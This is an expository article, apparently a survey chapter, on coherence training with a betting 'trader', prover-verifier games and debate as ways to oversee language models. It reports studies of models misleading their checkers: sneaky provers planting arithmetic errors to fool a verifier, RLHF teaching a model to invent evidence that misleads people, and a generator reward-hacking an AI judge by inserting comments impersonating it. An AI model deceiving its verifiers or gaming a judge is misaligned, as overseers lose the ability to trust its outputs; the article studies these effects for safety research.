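GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. They nearly disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one conversation. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase them tenfold. Random variation caused few of the contradictions, since 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions.

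*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions about future events. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, a trader could exploit more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the trader could exploit only 3 of 30 scenarios for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for the smaller Gemma-4-31B. These models can evidently follow the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers, but users who ask in separate conversations don't get that benefit.

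Newer models still contradict themselves, though the best do so only slightly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as how likely a news source is to be careful and how likely the claim is if the source is or isn't careful. The direct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the values calculated from its other answers. Potash chose this test because the research organisation LawZero has proposed a safer kind of AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, and would penalise such inconsistencies when training it.

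Within every model that Potash tested, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly because two different answers to one question can't both be right. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. When the two conflicted, the computed answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was more accurate on average for Claude Haiku 5.5.

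That may be why removing contradictions does not reliably improve forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote a program that asks GPT-4o mini for several related forecasts and replaces them with consistent ones. The new forecasts came closer to satisfying the rules the program enforced, but they did not reliably satisfy other rules or become more accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% for every question would pass several checks, including those for negation and paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model could learn to satisfy a fixed list of checks without improving, and suggest an opponent that looks for checks the model will fail.

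In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the value of the linear program as a training penalty and having a second model devise the problems. He stresses that the penalty can't replace other training signals, because a coherent model can hold arbitrary beliefs.

### The trader's profit as a training loss

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models with such a penalty. Let $q(A;c)$ be the probability that the model gives to an affirmative answer when asked about claim $A$ in format $c$, such as an English true-or-false question. The trader makes two kinds of bet, with guaranteed profits of

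$$\frac{|q(A;c)+q(\text{not }A;c)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|q(A;c_1)-q(A;c_2)|}{2}.$$

The first is the bet against prices of 0.8 and 0.4. In the second, the trader buys a ticket on the claim in the cheaper format and sells one in the other. Both tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so the trader keeps the price difference.

The full training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\cdot\text{profit}+\mu\,\big(q(A;c)-t\big)^2.$$

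The task loss trains the model to answer factual questions. The profit term serves as the consistency function that Pres and colleagues describe. The last term is the anchor, which applies only to claims with known answers; $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Dragonevskiy limits the trader to groups of at most $k$ logically related claims. With $k=2$, it can bet on a claim and its negation or on two phrasings of one claim. With $k=3$, it can also bet on a group such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Suppose the model prices these at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Any two of these prices are consistent, but all three together are not, because two claims that each have a probability of 0.8 must both be true at least 60% of the time. The trader can make at least 0.1 per unit staked by selling a ticket on each of the first two claims and buying one on the third.

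Without a limit on $k$, checking for coherence is NP-hard. If a model is certain of many compound claims, such as "A or not B" and "B or C", its prices are coherent only if all the claims can be true at once. Checking this is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it efficiently in every case. If $k$ is fixed, the number of groups grows only as a power of the number of claims, and each group needs a small calculation. Dragonevskiy concludes that a model or a person can be coherent only to a degree, and proposes this degree as a measure of "understanding".

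Dragonevskiy also argues that a trader would punish overconfidence at the end of a long argument. Suppose "A", "if A then B" and "if B then C" are each priced at 0.9, where "if A then B" rules out only the case in which A is true and B is false. Coherent prices for C then lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so a model that priced C at 0.99 would lose money to the trader. But adding more links at 0.9 would lower only the bottom of this range, so a model could still price the conclusion at 0.9 after ten doubtful steps without giving the trader anything to exploit.

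### Why predicting text leaves contradictions

Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text. Dragonevskiy shows how this objective can itself produce contradictions between phrasings. Imagine a corpus by two authors who contribute equally. The first always asserts A and the second always denies it. The first writes in style $c_1$ with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise in style $c_2$, while the second favors $c_2$ to the same extent. A perfect predictor uses the style to infer who is writing, so its prices are

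$$q(A;c_1)=\frac{1+\rho}{2},\qquad q(A;c_2)=\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

The theorem gives the trader's profit as $\rho$ on one pair of tickets, or $\rho/2$ per unit staked. If each author uses the favored style 80% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.6, the prices are 0.8 and 0.2, and the profit is 0.3 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would not help, because this predictor already does its task perfectly.

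Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is being reasonable, since the style is evidence about the author, but points out that a user's choice of language or question format is no evidence about whether A is true. An assistant should therefore give the same answer whichever the user chooses, even though a good imitator of the corpus would not. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the inconsistency in real models has this cause, because developers train assistants further after this stage, and a model may also understand one format less well. Making the two prices equal also doesn't establish which author is right.

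### A measurement that nearly ended the project

Before each main experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote the criteria for success in a dated file, though not in an outside registry. The first experiment measured four small models without training them: SmolLM3-3B and the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if the median profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, so by that criterion the project should have ended.

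A second look at the data found large profits on some bets that the median did not reflect. When the same claim appeared as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, the average profit was 0.151 for the 1.5B model, 0.021 for the 3B and 0.064 for the 7B. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent on capital cities, but on river lengths the trader's median profit from negation and paraphrase bets was 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Because these weak spots were found after the planned test had failed, they are weaker evidence than a pass would have been, but the later experiments used new criteria set in advance.

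Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement, which uses only the probabilities of the answer's first token. Dragonevskiy discarded an early run because the letter for one option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 in its first-token probabilities, but by only 0.122 in the probabilities it wrote out.

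### Two ways to collapse

The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B. Four control runs trained the model only on facts. Four other runs used the same facts and added the profit penalty at $\lambda=1$, without the anchor. A formula supplied the trader's best bets, so the trader needed no training. On new claims, the median negation profit was 0.003 after training with the trader and 0.331 in the control runs. But average accuracy on facts was lower with the trader, at 78.9% compared with 86.2% in the control runs. On questions that required chaining two comparisons, it was 70.4% compared with 95.0%.

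These averages combine very different outcomes. The best run matched the control on both kinds of question while keeping its negation profit at 0.006. Half of the runs collapsed in one of two ways, both of which leave the trader with no profit. In the first, the model gives every claim a probability of 0.5 in every format, so the probabilities of a claim and its negation always add up to 1. In the second, its probabilities are extreme and consistent but no longer depend on whether the claims are true. For example, a model might give 0.99 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.01 to its negation in every format.

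Making prices coherent doesn't have to make them less accurate, because moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. In the example with prices of 0.8 and 0.4, the nearest coherent prices are 0.7 and 0.3. This move reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.18 if the claim is true, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false. But the trader can't exploit prices of 0.5 and 0.5 either, and their error is 0.50 in both cases, which is much worse if the claim is true. The profit term doesn't favor the nearest coherent prices over any others, so something else has to keep the model accurate.

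### What the anchor and the trader each contribute

The next experiment added the anchor with $\mu=0.5$, reduced $\lambda$ to 0.3, and used ten runs for each method. It checked the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combined score for coherence and accuracy on separate validation questions. A later experiment used the anchor without the trader. The table also includes the four earlier runs with a trader but no anchor. Negation profits are medians, and cross-format profits are averages.

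| Training | Negation profit | Cross-format profit | Facts correct | Chained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and trader (earlier runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported | not reported |
| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

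With both the anchor and the trader, the model became much more coherent without a measurable loss of accuracy. The 1.6-point gain over the control on facts is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 3 points. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

Four anchored runs with $\lambda=1$ also did well, scoring 85.0% on facts and 95.1% on chained questions, so the weaker penalty doesn't explain the recovery. Choosing the best saved version could also have helped by discarding collapsed models, and no experiment separates this from the effect of the anchor. The anchor and this selection step both use known answers, so the method still needs labels.

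In runs without a trader, the anchor alone reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118. Adding the trader reduced it to 0.0015. The anchor helps with negation because it trains the model to assign 1 to a true claim and 0 to its negation, which already add up to 1. Across formats, the anchor alone gave no improvement, and the whole reduction came from the trader.

Some of the coherence carried over to bets that the trader had never made. Training on pairs of claims reduced the average profit on groups such as "X is higher than Y", "Y is higher than Z" and "X is higher than Z" from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015. Dragonevskiy had expected it not to help with groups of three. Training on facts alone raised the profit to 0.020. For groups such as "A", "B" and "A and B", there was no clear change in the earlier experiment without an anchor.

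The method also worked on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. When Dragonevskiy tested it with a Russian negation phrase that was not in the training data, the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control, so the model had learned more than a response to one phrase. With the original phrase, the median was nearly zero, but the average was still 0.076, down from 0.221, evidently because a few claims remained highly exploitable.

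### Correcting the answers without training

Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the model unchanged and replace its prices with the nearest coherent ones whenever it answers. On 412 factual claims, this raised the untrained model's accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered its accuracy on pairs of phrasings by 3.3 points, to 46.8%.

That loss is compatible with the guarantee about squared error. Suppose a model prices one phrasing of a true claim at 0.6 and another at 0.1. If any price above 0.5 counts as a "yes", one answer is right. The nearest coherent prices are both 0.35, which makes both answers wrong, even though the total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.85. When a model is right only about half the time, averaging two answers can easily make both wrong. The trained model did better on facts, but it had also learned from labelled examples, so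 the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the trader.

### A trader that finds its own bets

In these experiments, a program had information about which claims were negations or paraphrases of each other. In ordinary text, a trader would have to find these relations itself. Dragonevskiy tested a simplified version of this task with a small neural network as the trader. The network divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys, which presented unrelated claims as if they were logically connected. Its inputs were the prices and clues such as negation words and shared vocabulary, with no labels showing which bets were genuine. It learned from its guaranteed profits, which were always zero on the decoys.

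The share of the trader's stake placed on genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%. The model it trained against had a median negation profit of 0.000, a cross-format profit of 0.041 and 83.6% accuracy on facts, close to the results with the exact trader. But its accuracy on chained questions was 73.5%, against 91.4% with the exact trader. This shows that a trader can learn to find contradictions from profits alone. The clues to contradictions are much easier to use in templated text than in ordinary writing, where Dragonevskiy has not yet tested the method.

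### Larger models and unwarranted confidence

Training the 7B model with the same settings cut its negation profit from 0.118 to 0.000 and its cross-format profit from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the planned halving. But accuracy on facts fell to 51.3% in one of the four runs, and another run narrowly failed the stability test. Two runs with $\lambda$ halved and two with $\mu$ raised to 0.8 avoided the collapse. This suggests that the settings need adjusting for each model size, though four runs are too few to be sure.

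The first experiment had seemed to show that larger models were more coherent even before training. Dragonevskiy later measured how confident their answers were, on a scale from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). The 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question, while the 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Some questions were about invented objects, where a model often has no basis for certainty. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to an invented ball being in a certain box and 0 to the negation, its answers are perfectly coherent but its confidence is unjustified.

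Dragonevskiy therefore concludes that some of the apparent coherence at 7B is unwarranted confidence, a milder form of the second kind of collapse. This problem doesn't affect every model, since SmolLM3-3B was much less confident about invented content than about real facts. But it means that a low trader profit isn't enough to show that a model's beliefs are sensible.

One proposed remedy is to let the model state a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For an invented claim, it could give a range of 0.2 to 0.8 to show that it has little evidence. The model would buy a ticket at the bottom of its range and sell one at the top, so a trader could make a sure profit only if no coherent set of probabilities fitted inside the ranges. However, a model that always answers "0 to 1" can never lose, which gives training another way to collapse. Training would need to reward narrower ranges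 while punishing precision that the evidence doesn't support. Dragonevskiy conjectures that these two pressures would balance at a range that reflects the model's uncertainty, but has not tested this.

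## Provers and verifiers: training answers that a weaker model can check

A trader can exploit a model's contradictions, but it cannot profit from a false claim that is consistent with everything else the model says. Prover-verifier games target false claims directly. A prover gives an answer and an argument for it, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept the answer. The verifier plays the same role as the validator in the earlier games, but it is a separate network that learns from known correct answers. The prover should learn to write arguments that the verifier can check.

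The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a limited but trusted verifier gets reliable answers from a powerful but untrusted prover. A proof system is complete if some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had neural networks learn such a system by playing a game.

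### Why the game needs an opposed player

Each question $x$ has a true answer $y$, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sends a message $z$, and the verifier then gives each answer a probability $p$. The two players try to minimize different losses:

$$L_{\text{verifier}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad L_{\text{prover}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(1\mid x,z)\big].$$

The verifier minimizes its loss by answering correctly, while the prover minimizes its loss by getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the true answer is. The players therefore have the same loss and cooperate when the true answer is "yes", but are opponents when it is "no".

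In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign hidden in a small image was blue. It could examine only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. If the game had instead rewarded both players for correct answers, the prover could have sent one signal for blue and another for red, and both would have earned the full reward if the verifier had followed the signal without looking. In the opposed game, this code fails because the prover would send the signal for blue every time, and the verifier would learn to ignore it. A message is useful only if the prover can't produce an equally good one when the answer is "no". The coordinates of a blue plus meet this condition because the verifier can check that location.

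To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifiers and trained provers only to fool them. The verifier from cooperative training accepted every false claim, while the verifier from the opposed game rejected them all. When the researchers optimized the messages directly, a stronger attack, about 99% of the claims the second verifier accepted were still true.

The outcome also depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, any informative message helps the verifier say "no" when it should, so the prover does best by sending noise. If both players choose at once, a verifier that ignores all messages can be in equilibrium, like the validator that guesses at random in the consensus game. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the prover then makes its best reply (a Stackelberg game), the equilibria are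 exactly the complete and sound systems. Their proof restricts the strategies the players can use, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that without those restrictions, the equilibria can fail to match the valid proofs.

### One round of training

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. Their prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, is prompted to play two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones, and both should convince the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

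Each round begins by training the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the initial model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, using the preference-training loss with its own scores in place of log-probabilities. A small extra term keeps the scores near zero. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier. It writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and its reward depends on how far each score is above or below the batch average. The table shows this rule with invented scores.

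| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect, convincing | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

Both phases use known correct answers. The first phase uses them to label the verifier's training data, and the second uses them to decide whether the prover has done what its role requires.

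OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two of the sneaky prover's solutions to a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75. Such solutions join the verifier's training data in the next round, so the same trick stops working. Only the data carries over, since the models start afresh each round.

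A simpler reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score if the answer suited its role and a fixed penalty otherwise, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers settled into recognizable styles, which let the verifier tell which prover had written an answer instead of checking the arithmetic. A small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout training with this reward. Under the reward rule in the table, it could do so easily by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

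### Results on school mathematics

The verifier became harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained against the verifier from each round generally needed more and more steps to find a weakness. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions filled with repeated phrases. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, possibly because a prover of equal size can more easily predict its mistakes.

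To test whether people benefit too, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimized solutions. On the helpful prover's solutions, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended about as accurate as they were on the initial model's solutions. The training therefore raised the model's accuracy without making its solutions harder or easier to check.

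Contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. The pilot had only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, it is a problem for the method, because Kirchner and colleagues count outputs as legible to people only if similar-looking incorrect outputs can't fool them. The sneaky prover's tricks become subtler, and only the verifier is trained on them.

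Training for checkability also limited accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's result as half of the possible improvement. Part of the loss may arise because the model has to work out the answer in the same text that it has to make easy to check.

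A similar tension appears in newer models not trained for checkability. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of the reasoning of 12 open models and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). But the reasoning of Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, helped the most, so a strong model's reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow.

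### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this into a game. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution $s$ in one of two roles. The faithful translator $\tau$ has to keep the solver's final answer, while the sneaky translator $\tau'$ sees the true answer $y$ and has to argue for a different one. With $v$ for the verifier's score, the translator's payoff is

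$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,\text{answer kept}\big)+r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,\text{answer wrong}\big)\Big].$$

The reward $r$ is always higher if the translator has met the condition of its role, and in that case it increases with the score. The verifier's reward falls with each error in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and no incorrect ones. If the verifier accepted any incorrect solution, the sneaky translator could gain by switching to it. A translator that changed the solver's answer could gain by restoring it. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator still has to present the wrong answer, and the verifier rejects it. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available,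 so it doesn't show that a weak verifier can learn to play this well.

In the experiments, the solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the faithful translator 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%. The comparison favors the new method because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer, so it can match the solver's accuracy by doing little more than copying. The ordinary game's prover also had to write its checkable solution without rough work first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be a main cause of its low score.

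Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168 without showing the final addition. The sneaky translator goes through the same steps but answers 126. The faithful version had become shorter, but it had lost the one step that a reader would need to see why 168 is right and 126 is wrong.

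*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately rates whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning includes every step needed. The library solution would score well on readability and badly on completeness. A faithful translator can also give a different argument from the one the solver used, as long as the final number is the same.

### A convincing solution can still be wrong

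Checkable answers could help with alignment if AI systems do work that people can't evaluate unaided. A small, trusted verifier could screen a stronger model's work, and people could check some of it themselves. But in both OpenAI's method and the decoupled one, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the argument contains an error. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having experts grade whole proofs. Their verifier learned to predict the grades, but it could earn full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly even if it made up the flaws, so they trained another model to check that the reported flaws were real. A proof writer trained against the improved verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system has no sneaky prover, and its training started from expert grades,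 although automatic labels replaced them in the last two rounds.

Rewarding a model for approval alone, without checking against known answers, does much less to keep its answers correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long texts, with a reward that imitated human judgments of its arguments. People given three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of its incorrect answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, while its accuracy barely improved. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Kirchner and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% in early rounds, and the verifier recovered only because known answers showed which of the new solutions were wrong. They hope that training on problems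 with known answers will also make a model's other answers checkable, but they haven't tested this.

The sneaky prover is a risk because the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. But a sneaky model can also help train a critic. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a sneaky generator to plant errors in single steps of a solution and a critic to find them. A planted step counted as an error only if it reduced another model's success rate on the problem from at least 75% to zero. The critic's accuracy on a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

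A trained verifier is known to resist only the attacks that researchers have tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with self-proving models, which must convince a fixed verifier written by hand. Such a verifier can be sound against every possible prover, but people rarely know how to write one outside mathematics and similar fields.

A learned verifier could become stronger if it can ask the prover questions. In theory, a verifier that receives a single message can check only claims with short proofs, while one that can question the prover over many rounds can check a class of claims that is probably much larger. Hammond and Adam-Day tested several prover-verifier games, including debate between two provers, on programs with planted bugs. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The verifier was around 11% more accurate in games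 where it could ask questions than when it was trained alone. But the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many correct programs, and correcting this in training made it much more accurate without any prover.

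## Debate before a weaker judge as a way to train

Prover-verifier games need known answers to train the verifier, while debate is proposed for questions whose answers nobody knows. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by self-play on a game in which two copies of a model see a question, state different answers and take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than the debaters, then picks the one who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, unlike the debates in which copies read one another's work and then vote. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

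The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by giving an answer it can defend honestly. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge might favor Bali until the first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, then might favor Bali again on hearing that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should end when neither debater can add anything that would change the judge's mind.

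In a small first test, two programs revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, each trying to make it predict a different digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Tracing a false total to a false fact

A debater can expose a false claim by asking for more claims until one of them conflicts with something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below some limit. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split her total between the two halves of the range, picks a half where her count is wrong, and asks her to split that count the same way.

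| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. If her two counts had not added up to her earlier total at any step, she would have contradicted herself and lost at once. The judge only has to add small numbers and check one number at the end. For a range of about a billion, 30 such steps are enough. If Alice's total is true, she can give the true count at every step and Bob cannot win.

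Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory. They replace the judge with a program $H$ that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question. On its own, $H$ can answer only questions in the class P. If a single adviser may show it a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. In a debate, the answer to question $q$ is "yes" if

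$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, the first debater can choose an opening statement and answer every reply so that the judge eventually says yes. As far as anyone knows, each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and finding the best move in a game of Go with a turn limit.

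The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can establish, but it assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs. Neither assumption holds for language models or people, and Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy.

### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

To win the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and finding out may take as much work as counting all the primes himself. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, but a real debater might be sure that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Elizabeth Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many subclaims and hide the flaw in one that is easy to write but extremely hard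 to refute.

In late 2019, Barnes worked on debate at OpenAI with a team that studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes cross-examination as one of the team's ideas. Questions can expose a debater who hides what it knows, but they don't help if neither debater can locate the flaw in an argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives a theoretical model of debate in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it can do only a polynomial amount of computation and its opponent can do far more. Self-play training should then favor the correct answer, but only if the side giving it can construct and defend an argument within that limit.

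The same three researchers addressed obfuscation directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version, the second debater doesn't need to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues there.
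4. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the judge checks it.

The prover gains if the truth differs from the estimate in the direction the prover predicted. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99. These estimates are right on average, so a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't expect to gain from them. The estimator can still reject the conclusion, because it depends on all 100 steps.

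However, an honest prover may also need 100 steps. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99 and treats their errors as independent, it gives the conclusion a probability of only 0.37. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. It also assumes that the estimator plays a best response to the prover.

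Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game on questions about long reading passages. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had stronger models check the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. But the prover's policy hardly changed during training, the debates were shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows that small models had trouble learning the game, which leaves open whether it works for models that can learn it.

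### Training a generator and a critic together

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave an early sign that training could help. Preference training the debaters on debates about reading passages made judges more accurate. The experimenters assigned each debater its side, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

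Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a judge model's opinion as the reward, which can lead to reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, slightly more than the larger model could before training, but the larger model soon overtook it.

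In the baseline, the generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the generator's model also acts as a critic, using a different prompt, and argues against the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favor the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both roles think in private first and train the same weights. A third version replaces the judge with the known answers to show what perfect feedback could achieve.

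The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The difference between debate and the baseline is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their calculation overstates how certain it is, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider debate's stability more important, because without known answers nobody could tell when the baseline had peaked and training should stop.

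Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Slower learning may explain some of this delay, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic, but it wouldn't explain why debate also reached a higher peak.

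In the baseline, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the generator still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks.

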